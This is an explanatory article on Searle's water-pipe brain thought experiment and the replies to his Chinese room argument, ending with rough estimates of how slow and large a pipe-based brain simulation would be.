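# Searle's water-pipe brain, and how speed and size affect judgments about understanding

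## The Chinese room and the claim that a program can understand

The water-pipe brain is a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025). A man opens and closes valves in a huge system of pipes that copies the wiring of a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces sensible answers in Chinese, but Searle held that nothing in the arrangement understands Chinese. He published the example in 1980 as one step in his Chinese room argument against the claim that a computer could understand language just by running the right program. Critics have replied that a brain made of pipes would be extremely slow and large, and that we may deny that it understands for those reasons, rather than because it really lacks understanding.

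Searle introduced the water-pipe brain to respond to critics of his Chinese room argument, so this section explains that argument first.

### Strong AI and the indifference to materials

By the late 1970s, some artificial intelligence researchers had begun to say that their programs understood English. Searle was most familiar with the work of Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose program answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Any reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger knows that he didn't, even though this isn't stated in the text. The program could print the same answer because it drew on a "script", a stock of general information about how restaurant visits go.

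Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, had no quarrel with such programs as tools for studying the mind, a project he labelled weak AI. His target was what he named strong AI: the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands, and has other mental states, simply because it runs that program. (He added in a note that Schank himself might not hold this.)

Strong AI builds on functionalism, a more general view of the mind. Functionalists think a state is a pain or a belief because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of the material that fills that role. The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995), compares mousetraps with water. A mousetrap can be made of wood and wire or anything else that does what mousetraps do, whereas water has to be H2O. Strong AI adds the claim that a computer program can specify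 the roles that make states mental.

It follows that a mind could run on very odd materials. Computers consist of simple parts called gates. An AND gate puts out a 1 if both its inputs are 1, and a 0 otherwise. In one electrical version, current reaches a magnet only when two input switches are both closed, and the magnet then pulls a third switch shut. Block describes another version with two caged mice and a cat on a leash. The cat strains hard enough to pull the leash only if both mice are released, and the leash then lifts a door that lets a third mouse reach some cheese. If a fed mouse counts as 1 and a hungry one as 0, this is an AND gate, computationally the same as the electrical one. A hydraulic gate would also work. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist, had shown in detail how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and a pile of small stones.

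*Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978) argues against the view that pain is a physical state of the body. Whatever physical state you pair with a given state of a program, some other device could probably run the same program without it. Functionalists liked this result because it allows a Martian with no neurons to be in pain. In The New York Review of Books in 1982, Searle described the same idea as a thesis of strong AI, which holds that our minds happen to be in brains, but any other computer with the right program would have a mind too. He thought this was a reason to be suspicious of strong AI, because if only the program matters, a computer made of toilet paper and stones must be able to understand Chinese.

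### The room

Searle proposed to test a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked the way the theory says all minds work. He imagines himself in the computer's place. He knows no Chinese and isn't confident he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese. People lock him in a room and give him a large batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching it with the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, for choosing which Chinese shapes to hand back in response to the shapes in that batch. He identifies the symbols only by their shapes, which is all "formal" means in this debate.

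He never learns that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call what he hands back answers, and they call the English rules the program.

After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. They also pass him stories in English, with questions in English, and he answers those as any English speaker would. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. But he knows what the English ones are about, and in Chinese he is only putting one squiggle after another. (Later writers call the person in this position the operator, or sometimes the demon.)

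Searle expected people to object that understanding comes in degrees, and he agreed that it does. He understood stories in French less well than in English, stories in German less well still, and stories in Chinese not at all. His argument needed only the clear cases at the two ends. He wrote that the computer's understanding "is zero," rather than partial like his understanding of German.

### The argument in steps

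*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the core of it roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

Searle relies on his own word for the claim that he wouldn't understand Chinese, which he is in a position to judge. Most of the trouble comes from the word "system" in the opening premise, which could mean the machine, the program, or everything in the room taken together. Schank's own group attributed understanding to the computer in the title of a 1978 paper and to the program in its text. Searle's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant if he plays the part of one of these and a different one does the understanding.

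By 1984 Searle had a more general version:

1. Programs are formal. They deal only in syntax, the shapes and arrangement of symbols.
2. Minds have contents. They have semantics, or meaning.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

The room is meant to support the premise that syntax doesn't guarantee semantics. The word "contents" brings in Searle's main technical term, intentionality, which is the property of being about something. A belief that it's raining, for example, is about rain. The term misleads many people at first, because intending to do something is only one example of intentionality. Sentences on a page are also about things, but only because people use them that way, and those people could have given the same marks a different meaning. Block calls this kind of intentionality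 derived, and calls the kind that doesn't depend on users original. Searle holds that any meaning in a computer's symbols is derived, and that the original intentionality is in the heads of the programmers and users.

The philosopher David Chalmers answered the 1984 version with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax isn't sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe isn't sufficient for making a cake. The conclusion is false, because people do make cakes by following recipes. A written recipe does nothing by itself, but following it causes physical changes in the ingredients, just as running a program causes physical processes in a machine.

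Searle's 1980 article contains the beginnings of a reply. He wrote that a formal program as such has no causal powers except the power to produce its own next step when it runs. Anything else the machine does comes from its particular materials, and the same program could always run on materials that don't do it. This seems right about cakes. A recipe, unlike a program, names its ingredients. But the argument leaves open whether understanding depends on the materials, as crumbliness does, or is more like addition, which is still addition when done with stones and toilet paper.

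Searle thought that understanding, like crumbliness, depends on physical makeup. It requires what he called the causal powers of the brain, meaning whatever in the brain's physical working produces mental states. He compared it to photosynthesis and the production of milk. Simulating such a process on a computer doesn't reproduce its physical effects, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Searle accepted that machines can think, though people often report that he didn't. He considered brains to be machines, and he thought experiments might show that Martians with a quite different chemistry have minds too. He denied only that running a program could ever be enough by itself.

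### The systems reply

Searle tried the argument on AI researchers before he published it, and one of their answers, which he labelled "Berkeley" (according to the Stanford encyclopedia, he traced it to Yale), is still the one most people think of first. According to this answer, the man is only part of a larger system that includes a ledger of rules, scratch paper, pencils and stores of Chinese symbols, and the system as a whole understands. In a computer he would be the central processor, and nobody expects that one chip to understand anything.

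Block points out that the systems reply makes two claims. The modest one is that Searle can't infer that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese from the fact that the man in the room doesn't. Similarly, even if Bill never sold uranium to North Korea, his company may have. The bold claim is that the whole system does understand Chinese. The modest claim is enough to block Searle's argument, but showing that strong AI is true requires the bold one, which the uranium example doesn't support.

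Searle's answer was to get rid of the rest of the system. Let the man memorise the rules and the stores of symbols and do all the calculations in his head. He can leave the room and work outdoors. Now there is nothing in the system that isn't in him, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so the system doesn't either, "because the system is just a part of him." (Whether a human being could memorise so much is something Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett had doubts about.)

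Searle was somewhat embarrassed to answer the systems reply even this far, because he found it hard to see how adding bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce a system that does. He also thought the reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. His stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, so if input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, the stomach would have a claim to it too.

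Memorising the program replaces an inference from part to whole with one from whole to part, which isn't obviously safer. The philosopher Jack Copeland gives the example that parts of our brains may solve the tensor equations we need for catching a cricket ball, though most of us couldn't begin to solve one. Block asks you to imagine running the Chinese simulation as a nine-to-five job. During working hours you do whatever the program dictates, so if someone speaks to you in English, you reply in Chinese, asking them to speak Chinese. At five you stop, and Chinese is meaningless to you again. If the simulated Chinese speaker decides to become a magician, his plans must wait until you're next at work. If you decide to become one, you quit your job, and he is gone. On Block's account, two thinkers share one body, one of them running the other, and your being unaware of the simulated speaker's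 thoughts doesn't show that he has none.

Searle anticipated the appeal to two subsystems. He said that they aren't alike, since the English one knows that the stories are about hamburgers and the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But that describes what the *man* knows about the Chinese symbols, and the dispute is about what the Chinese subsystem knows, if it knows anything. Searle also complained, fairly, that the only reason anyone has offered for crediting the subsystem with understanding is that it gives the right answers, when the original question was whether right answers are enough. Block more or less grants this. He says we'll believe in the second thinker to the extent that we already find the symbol-processing theory of mind plausible on other grounds. So memorising the rules doesn't refute the systems reply, but the reply gives a doubter no independent reason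 to believe that the subsystem understands.

### A mind that isn't the operator's

According to the virtual mind reply, a running program can create a mind distinct from both the operator and the whole system. Some critics prefer this to saying that the man plus the paper understands. Marvin Minsky and, separately, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested the reply as soon as Searle's article came out. Similarly, one video game console can run a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a dim one who speaks only English, though neither set of traits belongs to the console.

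David Cole has developed this furthest. If someone asks the room, in Chinese, how tall it is or what it had for breakfast, the answers won't be Searle's, because his height and his breakfast play no part in producing them. If the program also took questions in Korean, and the Korean answers expressed quite different memories and denied knowing any Chinese, there would seem to be two people answering. They can't both be identical with the one operator, or with the one system.

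This supports only the conditional claim that if running the program produces any understanding, the one who understands isn't the operator. That is enough to make Searle's report of his own ignorance irrelevant, but it doesn't show that anyone understands. The physicist Roger Penrose found it very implausible that a disembodied understanding could be associated with a person's rule-following without affecting that person's own consciousness, and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has been scornful of the whole argument.

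### Understanding and consciousness

Penrose's complaint shifts from understanding to consciousness, as do Searle's own later statements. The 1980 article is about understanding, in the sense of grasping what words mean. In 1992 Searle argued that nothing can have original intentionality unless it is conscious, meaning that it has experiences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* goes further and says that he simply equates intentionality with consciousness. By 2010 he was describing the 1980 argument as a demonstration that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford encyclopedia observes that the original argument doesn't directly support that conclusion.

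Anyone who rejects that link can judge understanding and consciousness separately. A program might understand Chinese without experiencing anything, and a robot might be roughly as conscious as a dog but understand no language. Block thinks the room fails as an argument about understanding, yet he doubts that the Chinese system experiences anything, since consciousness may depend more on how something carries out the processing than on the processing itself.

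Philosophers' reactions to the room don't always match their theories either. Bourget and Chalmers polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post on the results, *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% said the room doesn't understand Chinese and 18% said it does, while 33% were functionalists about consciousness. If roughly the same people answered both questions, quite a few functionalists don't think the room understands. They may be making Block's distinction in reverse, or they may think a man with a rule book is running the wrong sort of program.

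That last thought is compatible with agreeing with Searle about the ledger. Schank's program worked from a stock of information about restaurants, and a Chinese speaker's brain probably does nothing much like looking things up in batches of symbols. But something happens in her brain when she reads about the hamburger, and she does understand. Suppose, then, that instead of using scripts, the program simulates every neuron firing in her brain between the question and the answer. Would a machine running that program understand Chinese?

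## Searle's water pipes

Searle called this proposal the brain simulator reply, and he had heard it at Berkeley and MIT. In his account, the program simulates the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses of a native Chinese speaker while she understands a story and answers questions about it. (A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another.) The machine takes in stories and questions in Chinese, goes through the same firings, and puts out answers in Chinese. It can also run a set of programs in parallel, since the neurons in a brain presumably don't fire one at a time.

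People who give this reply also ask how she can understand the story if the machine doesn't. Her brain and the program go through the same steps at the level of the synapses, so anyone who says that she understands and the machine doesn't has to find a difference between them and show that it matters.

### An odd reply for a believer in strong AI

Before answering, Searle remarks that this is a strange thing for a supporter of strong AI to say. He had thought the whole idea was that we can know how the mind works without knowing how the brain works. If AI researchers had to do neuroscience first, he writes, "we wouldn't bother with AI."

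This is a fair criticism of people like Schank, who hoped to find the program for understanding stories without studying the brain. But the reply is consistent. If the brain does understand by running some program, a simulation of every neuron's firing should reproduce that program, even if we don't know which program it is.

The philosopher Andy Clark takes roughly this position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agrees with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but he thinks this is because the program describes the mind in units that are too large. Under his "microfunctionalism", the roles that make something a mind are fine-grained, at about the level of networks of neurons. So the brain simulator is a more serious challenge to Searle's argument than the rule book was.

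### The man at the valves

Searle's answer is to replace the room with plumbing. The man still knows no Chinese and still has a program written in English, but he now operates an elaborate set of water pipes with valves connecting them. It works like this:

1. The man receives some Chinese symbols.
2. He looks up in the program which valves he has to turn on and off.
3. He turns them. Each water connection corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain, so turning on the right taps corresponds to the right firings.
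4. When he has turned on all the right taps, the Chinese answer pops out at the far end of the pipes.

That is nearly everything Searle tells us about the machine. He doesn't explain how running water turns into written Chinese, or what the water does between one valve and the next. He just asks where the understanding is in this system, and concludes that there isn't any. His argument goes like this:

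1. The man doesn't understand Chinese.
2. The water pipes don't understand Chinese.
3. The man and the pipes together don't understand Chinese.
4. The system has all the formal properties of the firings in a Chinese speaker's brain.
5. So those formal properties aren't enough for understanding.

The conclusion follows from (3) and (4) alone. Hardly anyone disputes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, or that a heap of pipes doesn't. Those claims support the argument only if they give us a reason to accept (3), and supporters of the systems reply deny (3).

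In the original room, Searle could at least testify that he wouldn't understand Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the water-pipe argument no longer rests on this testimony. The man at the valves only helps the system's causal processes along, so his not understanding Chinese is little evidence about whether the system does. Since nobody can report from inside the pipes, we rely instead on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things.

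Searle gives two reasons for (3). He finds the opposite view absurd, and he argues that the man could, in principle, do without the pipes and carry out all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

### Is it absurd?

Searle said more about the absurdity in a 1982 exchange with Daniel Dennett in The New York Review of Books, where his example was a system of beer cans rather than pipes. He wrote that strong AI implies the beer cans must have a mind if they run the right program, not just that they might have one for all we know. On this view, they must also feel thirsty, worry about itemized deductions, or think Proust a better writer than Balzac if they run the right program for it.

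The idea that water pipes could understand does sound ridiculous, but so does the idea that a lump of wet tissue prefers Proust to Balzac, and we accept that only because we know it's true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the inventor Ray Kurzweil makes a similar point. He says Searle's argument could be turned around to show that human brains can't understand anything, because a brain only manipulates concentrations of neurotransmitters and the like, which are meaningless in themselves.

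Searle can reply that we know brains produce understanding but don't know that water pipes do. That's true, and it's a good reason not to assume that the pipes understand. But (3) is the claim that they *don't* understand, and a lack of evidence that they do isn't enough to establish it.

### What no single part can do

The obvious objection is that Searle reasons from the parts to the whole, concluding that the man and the pipes together don't understand because neither does alone. Many wholes can do things that none of their parts can. Copeland objects to this kind of inference in the Chinese room, and finds it "even more glaring" in a later version of Searle's example that uses a crowd of people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, the fact that the individuals don't understand Chinese doesn't imply that the simulation as a whole doesn't.

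The brain is a counterexample to the general rule. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland note that no neuron in their brains understands English, although the whole brain does. David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and aware of receiving neurotransmitters and releasing some to its neighbours. He thinks these neurons would find it implausible that their activity produces someone who understands English. They would be wrong, and the man at the valves may be no better able to judge.

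Dennett made the same complaint in his letter to The New York Review of Books. He had said earlier that he understands English and his brain doesn't, and Searle had compared this to saying "I digest pizza" while denying that one's stomach does. Dennett told him to change the verb, asking whether Searle's stomach eats pizza and which part of Searle enjoys it.

Searle replied that he had never argued from parts to wholes. He accepted that a whole can have features its parts lack. For example, the behaviour of water's molecules causes its liquidity, which is a real feature of the water even though no molecule is liquid. He thought understanding was related to neurons in the same way. He objected to the systems reply because neither the man nor the larger system "has any way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols." A normal speaker's brain has capacities that let her attach meanings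 to the symbols, and adding bits of paper to a man who lacks those capacities doesn't supply them.

Searle would presumably say the same about the pipes and about a single neuron. The neuron doesn't understand English, but it contributes to a brain that does, through biological processes that plumbing lacks.

This clears Searle of the crude fallacy, but it weakens the example as evidence. If the reason for denying that the whole system understands is that formal operations can't supply meaning, then the pipes no longer give us any independent reason to believe this. They only illustrate the claim, though I suspect most readers take them for evidence.

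The complaint about symbols also fits the pipes less well than it fits the room. The man with the rule book shuffles Chinese characters, and we can ask what gives each one its meaning. The water system has no characters between its input and output, only open and closed valves. The speaker's head has no characters in it either. Liquidity is also an awkward comparison for Searle, who wants to stress materials, because mercury, alcohol and molten iron are all liquid. Their particles are very different but can move past one another in much the same way.

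### Doing the firings in the imagination

Searle also reuses his answer to the systems reply. If someone says that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese, Searle answers that the man could internalise the structure of the pipes and do all the neuron firings in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and Searle says he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The earlier problem with memorising the rule book applies here too, since a person can contain a process without sharing its properties. There is also a new problem, because a man who imagines water pipes is only simulating them, with no water flowing. Searle insists in the same article that we shouldn't confuse simulating something with duplicating it. By that rule, the imagined pipes might lack whatever the real ones produce through their physical working, so the man's failure to understand Chinese while imagining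 pipes isn't evidence about whether the real ones understand it.

Searle has a decent reply to this. He is arguing against strong AI, which holds that only the formal structure matters, and that structure stays the same when the man imagines the pipes instead of operating them. A supporter of strong AI therefore can't object that some physical property of the pipes has been lost. The step works as well against strong AI as the memorised rule book did, with the same gap about what a person contains. It doesn't work against someone who thinks that the real pipes understand because of how they physically affect one another.

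### Causal powers and the wrong kind of stuff

Searle concludes from the pipes that the brain simulator simulates "the wrong things about the brain." It copies the formal structure of the firings but not the brain's causal properties, namely its ability to produce intentional states. He means the pipes to show that a system can have all the formal properties without the neurobiological causal ones. Later in the article he calls the formal pattern a "shadow" cast by the synapses, and accuses his opponents of claiming that the shadow is the real thing.

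Searle doesn't say in the article what these causal powers are, only that the brain has them. He later put this part of the argument into steps, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. He adds the premise that brains cause minds. It follows "trivially", he says, that anything else able to cause minds must have causal powers at least equivalent to those of brains. Since he has already argued that programs aren't sufficient for minds, he concludes that no artificial brain could get those powers just by running a program.

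You can accept all of this and still not know whether the water pipes understand Chinese. The steps imply that if the pipes do, they have powers equivalent to a brain's and didn't get them simply by running a program, but the steps don't show that plumbing lacks those powers.

Near the end of the article, Searle returns to odd ways of running a program, this time Schank's story program rather than a simulated brain. He imagines it running on water pipes, a set of wind machines, or an English speaker. Stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes, he writes, "are the wrong kind of stuff to have intentionality in the first place." He thinks the English speaker is the right kind of stuff but gets no extra understanding from the program.

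Searle left room for materials other than neurons. In his remark about the Martians, he called it an empirical question whether they have intentionality, like the question whether something with a chemistry different from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. Still, it's easy to read him as claiming that only neurons will do. Cuda (1985) comes close, taking Searle to hold that a conscious organism must consist of the proper material, with neurons as "the most obvious choice", though Cuda is discussing conscious states and the pipe passage is about understanding.

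I don't see why Searle treats whether Martians could understand as an empirical question but concludes that the water pipes couldn't. If nobody knows which of the brain's properties produce understanding, nobody knows which materials lack them. I think water pipes probably do lack them, but the article contains no experiment or theory that would settle it.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle compares simulated understanding to simulated rainstorms and photosynthesis to make his view more plausible. A simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar, and he sees no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand. He thinks people who do expect this are dualists without knowing it, because they treat the mind as independent of any particular physical causes.

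Searle's examples show that a simulation can lack the properties of what it simulates, but not that it always lacks them. His examples are all things like sugar, which a simulation doesn't produce. But if one computer simulates another computer adding two numbers, it does produce a real sum.

In the exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett asked what a brain program would lack that corresponds to the missing sugar. A program running on a real machine can control an oil refinery, not just simulate controlling it. Dennett called abilities like this "control powers". He reported that Searle had agreed in conversation that a program on a silicon chip could duplicate all the control powers of a human brain, and so could run a human body in all its activities. Dennett then asked where the physical effects of the powers the chip lacked would show up, since they wouldn't show up in anything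 the body did or said.

Searle saw nothing absurd in this. A steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train the same distance at the same speed, though they work on quite different principles. Likewise, Searle thought, a robot connected to a system of beer cans could behave exactly as a person does without having mental states.

Searle is right that matching behaviour doesn't prove matching insides. But an engineer can open both locomotives and look for a boiler, and a chemist can test for the sugar that photosynthesis produces. In a brain, Searle thinks we should look for understanding itself, which he takes to be real, physical and caused by neurons. He gives no test for it that we could run on a set of pipes, so the comparison doesn't show whether the pipes would pass.

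### Who opens the valves

All of this assumes that the water system has the same formal structure as the brain and differs only in its materials. But on Searle's description, the man turns the valves, whereas in a brain, neurons make other neurons fire.

I'll call Searle's version the operated water system. It can be pictured in two ways, and the article doesn't specify which is meant. In the first, the program works out the whole sequence of firings and the man turns the valves to match. The pipes then display the firings without affecting them, as a scoreboard displays the score of a match. In the second, the man checks which pipes have water in them before he looks up what to do next. The state of the pipes then affects what happens next, but only through his eyes, his program and his hands.

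To tell these apart, suppose someone secretly opens an extra valve halfway through. In a brain, an extra firing can change the firings that follow. If the pipes only record what the man does, he goes on as before and the answer is the same, though the extra water might spoil the output. If he checks the pipes, the extra flow may lead him to turn different valves.

The scoreboard version doesn't share the brain's causal organisation, meaning the pattern of which parts make which other parts change. If anything there simulates a brain, it is the man and his program, so this is the Chinese room again, with pipes that play no part in the simulation. The version in which he checks the pipes comes closer, because each valve does depend on the others in the right way. But all these dependencies run through the same man, whereas the brain simulator reply allowed for many programs working in parallel.

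In the water-pipe brain, a man stands between one valve and the next. The philosopher Jerry Fodor came to think that the man's similar position in the original room mattered. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1991 that a system runs a program only if its symbols are the immediate causes of their effects, with no person in between. On this definition, Searle's set-up doesn't run the program that the speaker's brain runs, so it can't show that running the program isn't enough for understanding. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of all the criticisms he'd received. He said Fodor was claiming, without argument, that the man fails to carry out the program's steps precisely because he sets out to carry them out.

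I think Searle has the better argument about the rule book. Someone who does a long division by following instructions has still done a long division. But the brain simulator reply is about neurons, and it's much less strange to say that part of what makes something work like a neuron is that other neurons set it off directly. Searle should be especially open to this, since he says that causal properties matter.

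We can easily remove the man by giving every valve a small tank with a float in it. Pipes from other valves fill the tank, and some pipes drain it. When the water gets high enough, the float pulls the valve open and a pulse of water flows to the next tanks. This is a crude copy of a neuron, which fires when the signals exciting it sufficiently outweigh those inhibiting it. Somebody still has to open the first few valves to enter the question, but after that the valves open and close one another. I'll call this the self-acting water system.

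Searle didn't discuss this version in the article. He would surely have said that it doesn't understand Chinese either, since it's still water and pipes. But he could no longer point to a man who doesn't understand Chinese. There's no program for anyone to consult, and a man who imagined the whole system would be putting himself back into one built to work without him. Searle would be left with the judgment that waterworks don't understand and the claim that they're the wrong kind of stuff.

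The self-acting system suggests a position that Searle leaves out when he offers a choice between formal properties and neurobiology. You could agree with him that a program isn't enough, because it could run on a scoreboard with a man behind it, but argue that what matters is causal organisation, which the self-acting system shares with the brain and the scoreboard lacks. David Chalmers defends a view of this kind about consciousness in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). According to his principle of organizational invariance, two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences, whatever they are made of. The operated system can't refute this view as it stands, because Searle removed much of the brain's organisation along with its neurochemistry.

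A reader commenting online on Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* raises a worry for supporters of machine minds: an ordinary computer that simulates a brain may be more like the operated system. The computer stores numbers that stand for neurons, and a central processor looks them up and changes them. If you ignore the central control, the simulated brain might never change state, so it may not share a brain's causal structure at the right level. The commenter becomes less sure that digital minds are conscious, but doesn't find the point decisive. That seems about right to me, because the dependencies exist in the computer, though indirectly, and nobody has shown that the indirectness matters.

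### Replacing the neurons one at a time

Some critics imagine turning a brain into a machine gradually. In his 1980 response to Searle, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing more and more of your brain cells with computer chips, each of which responds to its inputs exactly as the old cell did. Pylyshyn wrote that, on Searle's view, you'd keep speaking just as you do now, but at some point you'd stop meaning anything by it.

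The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version that again uses valves. A man called Otto has a disease that makes one of his neurons fail. Surgeons install a tiny artificial neuron beside it, which Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room, though neither he nor Otto knows this. When the neighbouring neurons send their signals, a light goes on in the room. Searle then follows his program to operate valves and switches, which make the artificial neuron release its neurotransmitters at the right time. As more of Otto's neurons fail, Searle takes over those as well. Nobody around Otto notices any change, which leaves open whether Otto himself does and, if so, when.

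At the end of this process, Otto's brain is very similar to the operated water system, connected to a body. If it understands nothing, then Otto's understanding either disappeared at a particular neuron or faded gradually, while he kept talking sensibly about everything, including how well he understood it.

Searle could accept that Otto would lose his understanding gradually. If you replaced the chlorophyll in a leaf a little at a time with something that couldn't do its job, the leaf would make less and less sugar, and no one would think this paradoxical. But you could measure the drop in sugar, while Otto's loss would never show in anything he said or did. It's also hard to see how he could notice the loss without it affecting what he said.

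Steven Savitt discussed the brain simulator in "Searle's demon and the brain simulator", a 1982 commentary on Searle's article. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), a blog post, names Savitt, Pylyshyn and Cuda as sources of the thought experiments behind Chalmers's best-known argument for organizational invariance. In that argument, Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons with chips and says it's implausible that her experience would fade while she still sincerely reported that it was as vivid as ever. The post describes the argument as enticing but unsuccessful. Searle published his own response, *The Chinese room revisited*, in 1982.

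Searle's 1980 article suggests what he would say about Otto. In it, he considers a robot that behaves just like a person and has a computer in its skull simulating every synapse of a human brain. He agrees that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit the robot with intentionality if we knew nothing more about it, but says we would stop once we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assumes that Searle would say the same even if the robot turned out to be one's spouse.

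### Nothing about speed

Searle calls the pipes "elaborate", but he doesn't say in his article how much space they take up, how long the man needs for one valve, or how long the people outside wait for their answer. His stated position doesn't depend on any of these details. When Dennett described Searle's concession about control powers in The New York Review of Books, he extended it to "a beer-can contraption suitably sped up and hooked up". In his reply, Searle didn't object to the speeding up, and repeated that such a system could match human behaviour exactly without having a mind. He'd have said the same about a water brain that answered as quickly as a person.

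But most of Searle's support for the claim that the man and the pipes together don't understand comes from readers finding the alternative absurd, which requires them to picture the system. They probably picture one man hurrying along a wall of taps. A Chinese speaker would answer the question about the hamburger in a second or two, and in that time the man might turn one tap.

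## How slow and how large a water-pipe brain would be

To work out how long the man at the valves would take, we need to know how many synapses the brain has and how often each one carries a signal.

The human brain has more than 86 billion neurons and some 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, according to Gawrylewski's *The brain, solved* (Scientific American, 2026). How often the synapses carry signals is less certain. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025), estimate that a patch of cortex under one square millimetre in area can produce a billion synaptic events a second, where an event is one signal arriving at one synapse. They model a patch of about that size with roughly 760 million synapses, which gives a rate of about 1.3 events per synapse per second. Helmholtz's *Faster than the Biological Model* (2022)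 gives only 300 million synapses for about a cubic millimetre of cortex, which would raise the rate to about three.

I'll assume one event per synapse per second, which may be a little low for the cortex and may also be wrong for the rest of the brain. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) places about 70 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons outside the cortex. I calculated the figures for the water brain below myself, and they could easily be off by a factor of ten.

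### One valve a second

Suppose the man turns one valve a second and ignores the synapses that carry no signal. He needs 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 3 million years, to reproduce the 10¹⁴ events in one second of the Chinese speaker's brain activity. I'll call the number of seconds a simulation needs for each second of brain activity its slow-down factor, which here is 10¹⁴. If the speaker takes two seconds to answer the question about the hamburger, the man takes over 6 million years.

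One valve a second is an optimistic estimate, because Searle has the man turn valves both on and off, which could double the time, and look up each move in the program. Even with only one line for each connection, the rule book would fill two billion volumes, at 50 lines a page and 1,000 pages a volume.

A design with fewer taps would have one for each neuron, feeding all its outgoing connections. If each neuron fires once a second, the man would have 86 billion taps to turn and could finish in about 2,700 years. But Searle says each water connection corresponds to a synapse, so I'll keep the larger number.

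Making the man faster wouldn't be enough to keep up with the brain, because he'd have to turn a valve every hundred-trillionth of a second. Light travels about three thousandths of a millimetre in that time, so he couldn't reach the next valve unless it was closer than that.

### A hundred cubic kilometres of pipes

The size depends on how much room each synapse needs. I'll guess one litre for the valve, its share of the pipes and the gaps between them, which is nearly the volume of a whole human brain. The total is then 10¹⁴ litres, or 100 cubic kilometres, a little more than the volume of Lake Geneva. A cube of that volume would be about 4.6 km on a side.

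A thousandfold change in the guessed volume per connection changes the side of the cube only tenfold. The cube would be about 460 metres on a side at a millilitre per connection, and about 46 km at a cubic metre per connection.

The system's size also makes it harder for the man to turn a valve every second, since he has to get from one to the next. Each thousandth of a second of brain activity involves about 100 billion events, or one for every cubic metre of the cube. If he can turn the valves for those events in any order, the next one is usually about a metre away, and one valve per second is just about possible. If he has to follow the exact order of the firings, the next valve is on average about 3 km away. Walking there would take over half an hour, even ignoring the climbing, so one second of brain activity would take him about 7 billion years.

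### Without the man

In the self-acting water system, where the valves open and close one another, many valves can move at once. No one has to walk between them, so the system's speed depends on how quickly a change at one valve affects another.

If the pipes are always full, opening a valve sends a pressure wave along the pipe, which pushes out water that was already at the far end. Pressure waves travel through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so they would cross the cube in about three seconds, or perhaps five if the pipe walls flex slightly. A signal travelling at several metres a second crosses a human brain, which is about 15 cm long, in 20 to 30 milliseconds. Signals would therefore take 100 to 250 times as long to cross the water-pipe brain.

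This system would answer the question about the hamburger in roughly three to eight minutes.

These figures assume that each valve responds within about a second, so that valves are slower than neurons by no more than the pipes are slower than nerve fibres. They also assume that something along the way boosts the pressure waves, because friction would weaken them in a long, narrow pipe. If the pipes started out empty and water had to run through them at a metre a second, it would take over an hour to cross the cube. The slow-down factor would then be about 200,000, but the system would still be 500 million times faster than the man.

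The millions of years come almost entirely from having a single operator. He slows the system by a factor of 10¹⁴, while water slows it by a factor of only a few hundred. Eight billion people, each turning one valve a second, would finish the same work in about three and a half hours.

The few minutes that remain come mostly from the size of the pipes. A smaller water brain would be faster because its pressure waves would travel less far. To match a real brain's crossing time of about 25 milliseconds, the cube could be no more than about 37 metres on a side, as tall as a ten- to twelve-storey building. Each connection would then have half a cubic millimetre of space, and the valves would have to respond as fast as neurons do. I doubt anyone could build water valves that small and fast, though they would still be far larger than synapses.

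### Simulations that people have actually run

Researchers have been simulating very large networks of neurons on computers for over twenty years. A processor in these simulations works through stored numbers that stand for neurons and synapses. Its role is similar to that of Searle's man, but it works much faster and usually runs alongside thousands of other processors.

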